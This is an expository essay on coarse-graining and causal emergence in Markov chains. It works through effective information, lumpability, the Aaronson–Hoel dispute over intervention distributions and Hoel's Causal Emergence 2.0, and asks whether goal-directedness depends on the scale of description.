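# Coarse-graining, causal emergence and the scale at which goal-directedness is measured

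## What does it mean to describe a system at a coarser grain?

Coarse-graining means describing a system with fewer distinctions than it has. A physicist coarse-grains a gas by reporting its temperature instead of the velocities of all its particles, and a huge number of different particle arrangements share the same temperature. A neuroscientist coarse-grains a neuron by reporting that it fired and leaving out the ions that crossed its membrane. Describing a trained neural network by what it tends to do, while ignoring its internal activations, is also coarse-graining.

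In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that a coarse description of a system can be better than the full account at capturing causation. They applied a measure of causal strength to small systems at several levels of detail and found cases in which the coarse description scored higher than the fine one, which they called causal emergence. Other researchers have since disputed whether the gain belongs to the systems or to the way the measure works. How strongly a system seems to pursue a goal might also depend on how finely someone describes it.

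Grain is how finely a description distinguishes a system's states, variables or moments, and a scale is a particular description at a given grain. A coarse-graining is a many-to-one map that groups fine states into fewer coarse ones. The microscale is the finest description under discussion, and a macroscale is any coarser description derived from it. The microscale need not be fundamental physics. *Consilience in Causation*, a comparison of causal measures, gives the example of neuroscience, where the microscale may be the individual synapse.

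### States, chains and partitions

A state specifies everything the chosen description includes about a system at one moment. A Markov chain is a system that moves from state to state at random, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Its transition matrix lists those probabilities, with one row for each present state and one column for each next state, so every row sums to 1.

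The example used throughout has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to each of those three states with probability 1/3, and once in state 4 it stays there.

| Present state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

It is the smallest interesting member of a family of systems. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) defines this family for any number of states. Each system moves at random among all its states but one, and the remaining state always returns to itself.

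A partition sorts the states into blocks, with each state in exactly one block. The partition {1,2,3},{4} has two blocks, and each block serves as one coarse state. To get the coarse transition matrix, take a fine state in the first block, add up its probabilities of landing anywhere in the second block, and then average that sum over all the fine states in the first block. In symbols, for blocks B and C,

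P(B → C) = (1/|B|) × Σ p(i → j), summed over every i in B and every j in C,

where |B| is the number of fine states in B. For the partition {1,2,3},{4} this gives P({1,2,3} → {1,2,3}) = (1/3) × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1. The coarse system therefore has two states and each of them stays put. All the randomness of the fine description took place inside one block, where the coarse description does not look.

### When a coarse description is consistent

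The averaging recipe produces a matrix for any partition, but that matrix may not describe the system accurately. Under the partition {1,2},{3,4}, for example, the system enters {1,2} with probability 2/3 from state 3 and probability 0 from state 4. The recipe averages these to 1/3, which is wrong for both states.

The fault gets worse over time. Suppose the system starts in 3 or 4 with equal probability and an observer sees only the blocks. The chance that it is still in {3,4} after one step is 2/3. If it stays, state 4 becomes more likely than state 3, and the chance of staying for another step rises to 5/6, then to 14/15 after a second stay. The observer can predict better by remembering how long the system has been in the block, so the sequence of blocks is not a Markov chain, even though the sequence of fine states is. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic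 Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically destroys the Markov property.

A coarse-graining is consistent when its coarse states follow their own dynamics, regardless of the fine states inside them. This requires every fine state within a coarse state, or block, to have the same total probability of moving to each block, a condition mathematicians call strong lumpability. By a theorem of John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, which *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) restates, the block sequence is a Markov chain for every starting distribution if and only if the partition meets this condition. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates it with a weather model in which rain and snow merge into "bad weather". The merger works in that model because a rainy day and a snowy day have the same chance of leading to a sunny one.

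The partition {1,2,3},{4} passes. States 1, 2 and 3 each move to {1,2,3} with probability 1, and state 4 is alone in its block, so there are no other states whose probabilities must match its own. The averaging step in the recipe changed nothing here because the three numbers were equal.

Four states allow 15 partitions, counting the original description and the single block that holds everything. Six are consistent for this system: the five that keep state 4 in its own block, and the single block. The other nine group state 4 with one or two of the shuffling states and fail for the reason above. The single block passes the test but retains nothing about the system, so consistency alone doesn't make a coarse description good. Liu and Zhang (2026) make the same point about consistency conditions in general in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*.

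Liu and Zhang also state the condition in a form that applies beyond Markov chains. A coarse-graining is consistent if running the fine system for a step and then coarsening the result gives the same outcome as coarsening first and then running the coarse system for a step. Real data seldom satisfy this exactly, so they define a defect, the largest gap between the two outcomes over the starting points of interest, and call a description approximately closed if the defect is below a chosen tolerance. For {1,2},{3,4}, with the gap measured as the difference in the probability of a block, the defect is 1/3. For example, starting from state 4, the true probability of staying in the block is 1, but the coarse matrix gives 2/3.

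Work on causal emergence has not always required consistency. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* that the partition with the highest causal score may violate it. In the supplement to *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) applies a strict test, starting a random walker on every state, following it for five steps at both scales, and discarding the macroscale if the walker's behavior differs at all between them.

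### Intervention, entropy and mutual information

Watching a system is a poor way to learn what causes what. If the four-state system starts in state 1, it moves only among states 1, 2 and 3, so someone watching it learns nothing about what state 4 does. They can find out by intervening, which here means setting the system to state 4 and seeing that it stays there. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for an intervention that sets a variable X to the value x from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it.

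An intervention distribution gives the probabilities with which an experimenter sets the system into each of its states. The usual choice in this literature is uniform. If each of the four states has probability 1/4, the chance that the next state is 1 comes to

1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/4.

Zhang and colleagues defend the uniform choice by arguing that the result then depends only on the transition matrix, not on how often the system visits each state. Hoel compares this choice to a randomized trial.

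Coarse interventions need a convention, because the only way to put the system into "1, 2 or 3" is to put it into one of them. Hoel defines a coarse intervention as the average of the fine ones inside the block, so do({1,2,3}) means setting 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. Setting each of the two coarse states with probability 1/2 therefore sets the four fine states with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. This differs from setting each fine state with probability 1/4, and much of the later argument depends on whether it is fair to compare the results of the two experiments.

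Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X whose values have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Four equally likely states have an entropy of −4 × 1/4 × log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. If the distribution stays the same but an observer records only whether the state is in block {1,2,3} or block {4}, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, and the entropy drops to about 0.81 bits. Grouping outcomes can never raise the entropy of a given distribution, which is partly why the claim that a coarse description can carry more causal information sounds wrong at first.

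Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Take Hoel's example of a light switch and a bulb. Set the switch on or off with equal probability, and H(X) is 1 bit. Seeing the bulb settles the matter, so I(X;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With a broken bulb the remaining uncertainty would still be 1 bit and the mutual information 0. A dial with 256 settings that controls a bulb with 256 levels of brightness gives 8 bits. Effective information, the measure behind the original claim of causal emergence, is the mutual information between a system's present and next state when the present state is set uniformly at random.

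### Four ways to coarsen

Grouping states, as in {1,2,3},{4}, is the most general of the methods and the one most of the theory uses. It does not require the system to have parts.

Many systems do have parts, though, and then an observer can merge variables. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives a standard example from the physics of magnets, in which a single spin replaces a block of four spins, each up or down. The new spin follows the majority, with a tie counting as down, so the block's sixteen possible arrangements are reduced to two. Repeating the step on blocks of the new spins gives a series of coarser scales. Variables can also be merged without averaging. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, built "black boxes" out of several small elements and described each box only by its inputs and outputs. Any merger of variables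 also groups the joint states of the whole system, but many groupings of joint states don't correspond to any merger of parts.

Researchers can also coarsen a description in time by using longer time steps. A light that switches between on and off every second changes at every step if someone checks it every second, but appears constant if they check every two seconds. In the four-state system, the transition probabilities are the same over two steps as over one. After two steps from state 1, the system is in state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, as after one step, and a system in state 4 stays there. Lengthening the time step can therefore change a description or leave it the same, but it doesn't change the number of states. Researchers often combine the methods. For example, the black boxes of Marshall and colleagues can span several time steps as well as several elements.

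The last method matters mainly for systems that act. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a system acts, given what it observes, and a target variable is the variable over which a candidate goal is defined. Both can be described at a finer or coarser grain. For example, a thermostat might read the temperature to a tenth of a degree and turn the heater on below 19.5°C. An observer who drops the decimal will find that at "19" the heater is sometimes on and sometimes off, half the time each if all ten readings from 19.0 to 19.9 are equally common. An observer who rounds to the nearest degree will find that the heater is always on at 19 or below and always off at 20 or above. Both observers use whole degrees, but the edges of their blocks fall in different places, just as {1,2,3},{4} and {1,2},{3,4} both have two blocks but only one of them is consistent.

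The target can be coarsened separately. "Keep the room at 20.0°C" and "keep the room between 18 and 22°C" are candidate goals at different grains, and the same thermostat may do well on the second but badly on the first. Both kinds of coarsening change only the description, whereas fitting the thermostat with a cruder sensor would change the system itself, which might then behave differently.

### Grain and boundary

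Grain is easy to confuse with boundary, which is the choice of which variables belong to the agent and which to its surroundings. The thermostat might include only the sensor and switch, or also the heater, or even the person who sets the dial. Moving the boundary changes what counts as the agent without changing how finely anyone describes the temperature. For a language model, the boundary might contain the network alone or also the software that carries out its commands. Leaving out a variable can change either the grain or the boundary. A modeller who ignores a black box's inner parts but still counts them as inside the box has changed the grain, while one who assigns them to the environment has moved the boundary.

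Grain and boundary often change together in practice. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) arranges theories of consciousness by the level of description that is critical in each, from outward behaviour down to the coupling of an organism with its environment, and treats the levels as coarse-grainings of one another. But including the environment seems to change the boundary as much as the grain. Goal-directedness here means the degree to which the pursuit of a goal explains or predicts behaviour. If its measured value differs between two such descriptions, nobody can tell whether the change of grain or the change of boundary was responsible unless one of them was held fixed.

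Chandaria and colleagues also ask which properties survive coarse-graining. A simulated calculator still adds, because addition doesn't depend on what the calculator is made of, but a simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet, because the simulation leaves out the water. For each property there may be a critical level, the coarsest one that still retains what the property depends on. They ask what that level is for consciousness and leave the answer open.

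If Hoel and his co-authors are right, causal strength is a harder case than addition, because it can be greater at the coarse scale than at the fine one. Hoel (2026) opens *Quantifying emergent complexity* with some biologists' claim that there is "no privileged level of causation", and sets out to find which scales matter. Liu and Zhang hold that no view of a system is best until someone has said which property to improve and which coarse-grainings to allow. If causal strength can depend on grain, can goal-directedness too, and is any one scale the right one for measuring it?

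## How can a coarse description carry more effective information than a fine one?

Jaegwon Kim and others had argued that if the fine description of a system settles everything that happens in it, the fine causes already account for every effect and coarse causes add nothing. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) disputed this conclusion in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*. They agreed that the fine description settles everything and that the same causation shouldn't be counted twice, but they thought it was an open question which scale the causation should be attributed to. They tried to answer it by measuring causal strength at each scale.

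They used effective information (EI), which Tononi and Olaf Sporns had introduced in 2003 to measure how strongly one part of a system affects another.

### Determinism, degeneracy and EI

EI is the mutual information between a system's present and next state when an experimenter sets each of its n states with probability 1/n. Mutual information is symmetric, so EI is also the uncertainty about the next state minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the present state:

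EI = H(E) − (1/n) × Σ H(row i).

Here row i is the row of the transition matrix for state i, and E, which Hoel calls the effect distribution, is the average of all the rows. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, write the same quantity directly in terms of the transition probabilities:

EI = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i → j) log₂ [ n × p(i → j) / Σₖ p(k → j) ].

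This formula depends only on the transition matrix. The inner sum over j measures how much the row for state i differs from the average row. Hoel calls this the effect information of the state, and EI is its average over all states.

A system can have low EI because its transitions are noisy, so that one state may lead to many others. It can also have low EI because several states lead to the same place, so that the next state reveals little about which of them came before. Hoel and his co-authors measured the absence of noise with determinism and the overlap of effects with degeneracy:

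determinism = 1 − [(1/n) × Σ H(row i)] / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n

When degeneracy is subtracted from determinism, the ones cancel and leave [H(E) − (1/n) × Σ H(row i)] / log₂ n. The numerator is EI, so

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is 0 if the effects, taken together, are spread evenly over the states, and 1 if every state leads to the same successor. Hoel defines effectiveness as determinism minus degeneracy. It is 1 only when each state leads to a single state that no other state leads to. Four states that follow one another in a fixed cycle therefore have an EI of 2 bits, the maximum for four states, while a system that jumps to any of its four states at random has an EI of 0.

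### The four-state system at two scales

In the four-state system, the rows for states 1, 2 and 3 each have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the row for state 4 has an entropy of 0. The average is 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits. The effect distribution is uniform, so its entropy is 2 bits. The fine description therefore has an EI of 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

At the coarse scale, {1,2,3} and {4} each always lead back to themselves. The rows have no entropy, and the effect distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, so EI is 1 bit. Hoel and his co-authors call this gain of 0.19 bits over the fine scale causal emergence.

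| | Fine, four states | Coarse, two states |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 2 | 1 |
| Determinism | 0.41 | 1 |
| Degeneracy | 0 | 0 |
| EI in bits | 0.81 | 1 |

Coarse-graining always shrinks log₂ n, which lowers EI unless effectiveness rises enough to compensate. Hoel and his co-authors split the change in EI into these two parts. Here the loss of states lowers EI by 0.406 bits and the rise in effectiveness adds 0.594, for a net gain of 0.19 bits. The partition {1,2},{3,4}, which failed the consistency test, loses information overall and has an EI of just 0.08 bits.

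The same gain can come from removing overlap instead of noise. In the published version of *When the map is better than the territory* (2017), Hoel considers a deterministic system in which states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 again leads to itself. Its determinism is 1, but its degeneracy is 0.59, so its EI is also 0.81 bits. As before, merging the first three states raises EI to 1 bit.

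*Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) explains the arithmetic behind such cases. At a coarser scale, log₂ n always falls, but the entropy of the effects can rise. In the deterministic system, it rises from 0.81 bits to 1. Grouping outcomes can never raise the entropy of a given distribution, so the distribution must have changed in the coarse-graining.

The gain grows with the number of shuffling states. With seven shuffling states and one that stays put, fine EI is about 0.54 bits, while the two-block description still has an EI of 1 bit. As the number of shuffling states increases, fine EI approaches zero and coarse EI does not change. Hoel also shows that the merged states need not have identical transition probabilities. In his eight-state example, these probabilities differ across the first seven states, and coarse EI is still higher than fine EI, at 1 bit compared with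 0.81.

### Logic gates and model neurons

The 2013 paper applied the measure to small networks of binary units. Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), reprints the paper in full. For each network, the researchers calculated EI under every coarse-graining they allowed and reported the highest value. They required coarse descriptions to discard information about which unit was which. For example, they allowed units A and B to become one unit that is "on" if both are active and "off" otherwise, but not a grouping that separates "only A is active" from "only B is active".

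| Network | Fine EI (bits) | Coarse EI (bits) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four noisy AND gates, merged into two units | 1.15 | 1.55 | 0.40 |
| Six deterministic AND gates, merged into three units | 2.43 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Two bursting units, with pairs of time steps merged | 1.38 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Nine model neurons, merged into three groups over pairs of time steps | 0.59 | 3.51 | 2.92 |

An AND gate switches on only if both of its inputs are on. In the four-gate network, the gates sometimes misfire, and merging them in pairs raised determinism from 0.34 to 0.78. Hoel and his co-authors attribute 91% of the gain in effectiveness to the reduction in noise. The six-gate network has no noise, but many of its states lead to the same next state because an AND gate gives the same output for three of its four possible inputs. The merged units copy their input, and each state of the coarse network leads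 to a different next state.

The bursting units respond to two consecutive spikes with two spikes of their own. EI is only 0.16 bits when measured over one time step, because the mechanism takes two steps to operate. Measuring over pairs of steps, without merging anything, raises EI to 1.38 bits. Coarse-graining adds the last 0.62 bits, so most of the improvement comes from the longer window.

The nine model neurons form three groups, and each neuron fires spontaneously about half the time. A silent group stays silent unless a burst arrives from another group. At the coarse scale, each group is inhibited, receptive or bursting. The fine description has 18 bits of states over two time steps but an effectiveness of only 0.033, so coarse-graining had a lot of noise to remove.

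Coarse-graining cannot raise the EI of some systems. A coarse description with m states has an EI of at most log₂ m, so it cannot improve on a fine description whose EI is higher than that. A fine description with an effectiveness of 1 has a higher EI than every coarse one. If the fundamental laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, each physical state of an isolated system would have exactly one successor and one predecessor, and the most detailed physical description of the system would always have the highest EI. Hoel treats this as an open question. He adds that real systems are exposed to noise from outside, and that scientists often have to start from a scale well above fundamental physics.

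Hoel and his co-authors concluded from the examples that if causation should be credited to only one scale, and EI peaks at a coarse scale, then the coarse causes displace the fine ones. Kim's argument would still work, but in the opposite direction.

### The comparison with channel capacity

Hoel's 2017 paper explains the gain with a result from communication theory. A noisy channel receives an input and produces an output with certain probabilities, so a matrix of the same form as a transition matrix describes it. Claude Shannon defined the capacity of a channel as the largest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution achieves:

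C = max I(X;Y), taken over all distributions of X.

The four-state matrix can be treated as a channel. A sender who uses all four inputs equally often sends 2 bits per use, but 1.19 are lost to noise and only 0.81 arrive. A sender who treats inputs 1, 2 and 3 as one symbol and input 4 as another, and uses the two equally often, sends only 1 bit per use, but all of it arrives. That is the channel's capacity, the most any sender could get through reliably. Hoel compares a coarse description to an error-correcting code, which uses only some of the possible messages so that those arrive reliably.

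Hoel defines the causal capacity of a system as the highest effective information (EI) that any permitted description of it can reach. Changing the description changes the intervention distribution, which is how EI approaches the channel's capacity. Coarse-graining is one way to change the description, and leaving states out is another. In one of his examples, six of eight states jump to any of the eight at random and the other two stay put. EI is 0.63 bits for all eight states but 1 bit if the modeller leaves out the six random ones, and Hoel counts this as causal emergence too. He reports that the more ways a modeller has to change the description, the closer causal capacity comes to channel capacity.

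The comparison also shows that coarse-graining cannot increase EI when the fine-scale channel is weakly symmetric, meaning that the rows of its transition matrix all contain the same probabilities in some order and the columns all have the same sum. The uniform input distribution achieves the capacity of such a channel. EI at the fine scale already uses that distribution, so it equals the capacity.

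But capacity is a property of the fine matrix, so a sender with access to all four inputs can achieve it by using them with the right frequencies, without merging any. If the analogy holds, the same should be true of interventions.

### Holding the intervention distribution fixed

Suppose the experimenter sets the fine states with the probabilities that the coarse experiment implies, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, but records fine states instead of blocks. The next state is then 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/6 each and 4 with probability 1/2, which has an entropy of 1.79 bits. Half the time the system starts in a shuffling state and 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain, so the average uncertainty is 0.79 bits. The mutual information is 1.79 − 0.79 = 1 bit, the same as for the coarse description.

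If the experimenter sets each fine state with probability 1/4 but records only blocks, the blocks come up with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and the mutual information is 0.81 bits.

| Description | Fine states set 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | Fine states set 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Coarse | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

The fine and coarse descriptions have the same effective information as each other in both experiments. Causal emergence appears when someone compares the fine description in one experiment with the coarse description in the other.

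In this system, the next state shows only whether the previous state was 4, so the mutual information depends only on how often the experimenter sets state 4. To calculate EI, the experimenter sets it a quarter of the time at the fine scale and half the time at the two-block scale. For the partition {1,2},{3},{4}, which has three coarse states, the experimenter sets it a third of the time, and the score falls in between at 0.92 bits.

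The tie is not a peculiarity of this example. Let X be the present fine state, Y the next fine state, and f the map that assigns each state to its block. Learning X amounts to learning the block and then learning which state within the block it is, so the information splits in two:

I(X;Y) = I(f(X);Y) + I(X;Y | f(X)).

The last term is the information that the exact state adds for someone who already knows the block. It cannot be negative, so I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). The same argument applied to the next state gives I(f(X);f(Y)) ≤ I(f(X);Y). Together they give

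I(f(X);f(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y).

A coarse description cannot carry more information than a fine one if both use the same intervention distribution. This follows from the data-processing inequality, by which processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about another. The result holds for any intervention distribution and any partition, consistent or not. It applies to Hoel's coarse interventions when the fine states are given the matching probabilities, because he defines each coarse intervention as an average of fine ones.

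It follows that any gain in EI has the form

gain = (fine score under the matched distribution − fine EI) − (information lost by grouping).

Grouping states never adds information, so any gain can come only from the change of distribution. In the four-state system, that change adds 0.19 bits and grouping loses nothing. For the six AND gates, the inequality implies that the fine description would carry at least 3 bits if the experimenter set the gates so that all eight coarse states were equally likely.

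### Should both scales face the same experiment?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson centred his objection on this in a June 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. He worked through an eight-state system in which seven states lead to state 1 and the eighth stays put. Its effective information is 0.54 bits at the fine scale and 1 bit at the coarse one, a difference he called "a normalization issue". Uniform probabilities over the fine states don't give uniform probabilities over the blocks, because some blocks contain more states than others. If the coarse distribution had to come from the fine one, the exact state would always predict the future at least as well as the block, since the state determines the block.

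Aaronson accepts higher-level causes. He agrees, for example, that he scratches his nose because it itches, and thinks any orthodox reductionist would agree too. But he denies that the mathematics poses a problem for reductionism.

Hoel and his co-authors had deliberately chosen a separate uniform distribution for each scale. Their reasoning, reprinted in Hoel's thesis, was that a fair test at any scale tries all the alternatives at that scale equally often. Hoel later compared this to testing a light switch. He argued that how often people use a switch doesn't affect how well it controls the bulb, so a test should set it on and off equally often, even if the off position has more possible arrangements of atoms. He responded to the complaint that the experimenter imposes the coarse distribution by saying that the experimenter only reveals a causal structure that was already there, and that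 nature may sometimes drive a system with a distribution that is uniform at a coarse scale. Aaronson answered that nature might supply many other distributions too. Hoel also sent him a five-page response, after which Aaronson said that he stood by his post. The exchange prompted Hoel to write an explainer, *a primer on causal emergence*, in which he attributes the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory.

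The light switch is a good argument for setting coarse states equally often, but Aaronson's rule allows that, as long as the fine description is scored on the same experiment. Hoel needs the further claim that each description should be scored on its own uniform experiment, which makes the result depend on how many fine states someone has listed. Suppose a closer look at state 4 shows that it is really three states that shuffle among themselves, just as 1, 2 and 3 do. The fine description now has six states in two equal blocks. Its EI is 1 bit, so coarse-graining no longer adds anything, although the coarse states behave exactly as before. The original gain of 0.19 bits was therefore partly due to listing three states in one block and only one in the other.

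Hoel has since given a different reply to the point about prediction, arguing that prediction and causation are not the same. On his view, a complete description of the particles in a room could in principle predict a thermostat's reading but would be a poor account of what causes it. He may well be right, but EI is a mutual information, so it measures how well the present state predicts the next one under intervention. If the coarse account is causally better for some other reason, EI is the wrong measure for showing it.

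### Ambiguous coarse interventions

Eberhardt and Lee, in *Causal Emergence* (2022), also object to the distribution, which they describe as extraneous to the system. They object to the averaging too, because it hides ambiguity, as in the partition {1,2},{3,4}. An instruction to put a system into a coarse state is ambiguous if the result depends on which fine state the experimenter picks.

Their other complaint is that marginalization (dropping a variable from a model by averaging over its values) and abstraction (moving to coarser variables) do not commute. The order shouldn't matter, but with averaged interventions it can. For the same partition, the probability that the system moves from {1,2} to {3,4} in two steps is 1/3 if we drop the middle time step from the fine description and then group states, but 4/9 if we group states first.

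Neither complaint applies to the partition {1,2,3},{4}, because it is consistent, but Aaronson's objection does. Eberhardt and Lee's objection shows that a high EI doesn't guarantee a usable coarse description. Suppose that state 3 moves to state 4 with probability 0.1 and to states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each, with everything else unchanged. "Set the system to {1,2,3}" is now ambiguous, because only state 3 can lead directly to state 4. But merging the three states still raises EI from 0.73 bits to 0.89.

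A consistency test would deal with this by ruling out ambiguous groupings or limiting their ambiguity. According to Liu and Zhang, later work on maximizing EI has added a different requirement, that the coarse states predict the fine ones to a chosen accuracy. They argue that a usable coarse-graining must meet this requirement and also pass the consistency test by following its own dynamics closely enough.

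### Causal power or better explanation?

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts the calculations and asks what kind of emergence they establish. EI belongs to the interventionist tradition, in which a cause is something that people could manipulate to change an effect. Dewhurst thinks this tradition, particularly James Woodward's version, is an account of how scientists use causal claims and gives little guidance on what causal powers exist. A higher EI would then mean that a coarse description offers better causal explanations, not that the coarse scale has powers the fine scale lacks.

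Dewhurst answers those who insist that EI does measure powers by raising the problem of "fat-handed" interventions, which change more than one thing at once. Every coarse intervention is also a fine one, so a fine-scale process always accompanies the coarse one. The matched calculation supports him, because setting the blocks half and half is one physical act under either description, and both descriptions score 1 bit for it. Equal scores give no reason to say that the coarse causes displace the fine ones, and Hoel and his co-authors needed that displacement to reverse Kim's argument.

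Dewhurst still suggests that EI could help identify what Daniel Dennett called real patterns. A pattern is real in this sense if describing a system in terms of it captures regularities more efficiently than listing every detail. Which patterns do this is an objective matter, even though they add no new forces or powers. Dewhurst suggests that EI could also show where a science such as psychology or economics will do better with its own coarse variables. He calls this emergence epistemic, because it concerns what people can explain and predict. Hoel has said that his theory doesn't contradict accounts on which new laws or properties appear at higher scales. Dewhurst takes this as a sign that Hoel might accept that his theory so far accounts only for emergent explanation.

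### Other measures of causation

Comolatti and Hoel's *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), later published as *Consilience in Causation*, tested whether the gain is specific to EI. It compared fine and coarse descriptions using more than a dozen measures of causation, many from different fields, under several intervention distributions. Every measure showed causal emergence under at least some conditions. The gains were largest when the fine description had low determinism and high degeneracy, as the error-correction account predicts.

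The one exception Comolatti and Hoel found was that EI showed no gain when they replaced the uniform distribution with the observational one, the frequencies with which the system visits its states when nobody intervenes. The data-processing inequality requires this result, because the coarse frequencies are then just sums of the fine ones and both descriptions use the same distribution. Comolatti and Hoel credit Aaronson with raising this point. They answer that the effect information of individual transitions can still increase at the coarse scale even though the average does not, and that EI is therefore a conservative measure. That is true, but it doesn't help the original claim much, because if the average can't rise, gains for some transitions must be offset by losses for others.

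The results for the other measures are harder to dismiss, because many of those measures don't obey the data-processing inequality. One example is sufficiency, the probability that a cause brings about its effect. In the four-state system, setting state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/3, while setting {1,2,3} leads to {1,2,3} with probability 1. This difference remains no matter how often the experimenter sets each state, so Aaronson's objection doesn't apply to it.

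But sufficiency is also easy to raise, because a broader effect is easier to bring about. If all four states form one block, the block leads to itself with certainty, but that description is useless and its EI is correctly 0 bits. A good measure has to penalize such a merger, usually by taking into account whether the effect would have occurred without the cause. Comolatti and Hoel say the measures agree because they share these ingredients, determinism and degeneracy, which they call causal primitives. This makes the agreement weaker evidence than a dozen independent confirmations would be. It does show that the gain isn't confined to mutual information, and that whether it appears depends on which ingredients a measure combines and how.

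Hoel has moved away from EI. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, he lists the original theory's reliance on EI as a weakness and argues that EI underestimates causal emergence.

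## Does causal emergence single out one scale or several?

The 2013 theory selects the scale with the highest effective information (EI) and excludes the others. Hoel no longer accepts this rule. A brain has neurons, columns of neurons and whole regions, and a computer has circuits, machine code and an operating system. Scientists describe causes at all of these scales, but the rule keeps only one per system. It could even exclude the microscale in favour of coarse states that grouped together fine states that behaved differently, which Hoel now calls counterintuitive.

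His replacement, Causal Emergence 2.0, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Patterns* in January 2026. It drops EI, partly because of the objections to uniform interventions, and measures what each scale adds to the scales below it. The microscale still has a share of the causation, so coarse causes no longer displace fine ones as they did in the 2013 reply to Kim.

### Sufficiency, necessity and CP

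The new theory scores each scale by its causal primitives (CP). One version of the score combines the sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e with its necessity, which is high if e rarely follows when something other than c occurs:

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | some cause other than c).

Hoel averages both over all the transitions of a system, weighting each transition by how often it occurs under the chosen intervention distribution. Then

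CP = sufficiency + necessity − 1,

where subtracting 1 keeps the score between 0 and 1.

In the four-state system, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/3, so its sufficiency for state 2 is 1/3. If the experimenter picks one of the other three states instead, state 2 follows with probability (1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 2/9, so the necessity is 7/9. The transition from state 4 to itself has a sufficiency and necessity of 1. With uniform interventions, the average sufficiency is 0.5 and the average necessity is 0.83, which gives a CP of 0.33. At the coarse scale {1,2,3},{4}, each state is sufficient and necessary for its own recurrence at the next step, so CP is 1.

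The other version uses determinism and specificity, where specificity is 1 minus degeneracy:

CP = determinism + specificity − 1.

This is the same quantity as effectiveness in the older theory. Hoel reports that the two versions behave similarly when he adds noise or overlapping effects to a simulated system. He uses the second version for his main example, and so do the figures below, except where sufficiency is mentioned.

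### A path from the microscale upwards

To measure how much each scale contributes, Hoel follows a path of partitions that starts at the microscale. Each partition merges some blocks of the previous one, and its contribution is the change in CP at that step. Here is one path through the four-state system.

| Partition | CP | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| {1},{2},{3},{4} | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| {1,2},{3},{4} | 0.58 | 0.17 |
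| {1,2,3},{4} | 1 | 0.42 |

The first merger removes some of the noise, because it no longer matters whether the system moves to state 1 or state 2. The second removes the rest. In the new theory, causal emergence is the total gain after the microscale, which is 0.59 here. The path stops at two blocks because the formula for a single block would divide zero by zero, since log₂ 1 is 0.

A system usually has many possible paths, and Hoel gives a rule for choosing one. He first discards the inconsistent partitions and finds the remaining one with the highest CP. If several tie, he takes the one with the most states, since merging states further doesn't raise CP. He then uses the longest path of consistent partitions that leads to it. This search takes too long for a large system, so he suggests stopping when the gains become negligible or keep shrinking, but warns that a small gain may only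 indicate a local peak.

His main example has eight states, four of which have identical transition probabilities. CP starts at 0.66 and rises with each merger among those four, reaching 1 when they form a single coarse state that always returns to itself. The total gain is 0.33 (the published figures are rounded). The path continues until seven of the eight states share a block, but these later mergers do not increase CP.

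Because CP cannot exceed 1, the gain is at most 1 minus the CP of the microscale. As with EI, a microscale with no noise and no overlap rules out causal emergence. In replies to readers of his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel argued that only a model of the whole universe could meet this condition for certain, because outside noise can reach any smaller system. Following Pearl, he added that nothing could intervene on such a model from outside, so causation would disappear along with emergence.

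### How evenly do the scales contribute?

Two systems can have the same total gain but spread it differently along the path. Hoel calls a system top-heavy if most of the gain comes at the coarse end, and he measures the spread with emergent complexity. If a path has L steps after the microscale, divide the gain at each step by the total gain to get a share pᵢ. Emergent complexity is the entropy of these shares:

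EC = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over i = 1 to L.

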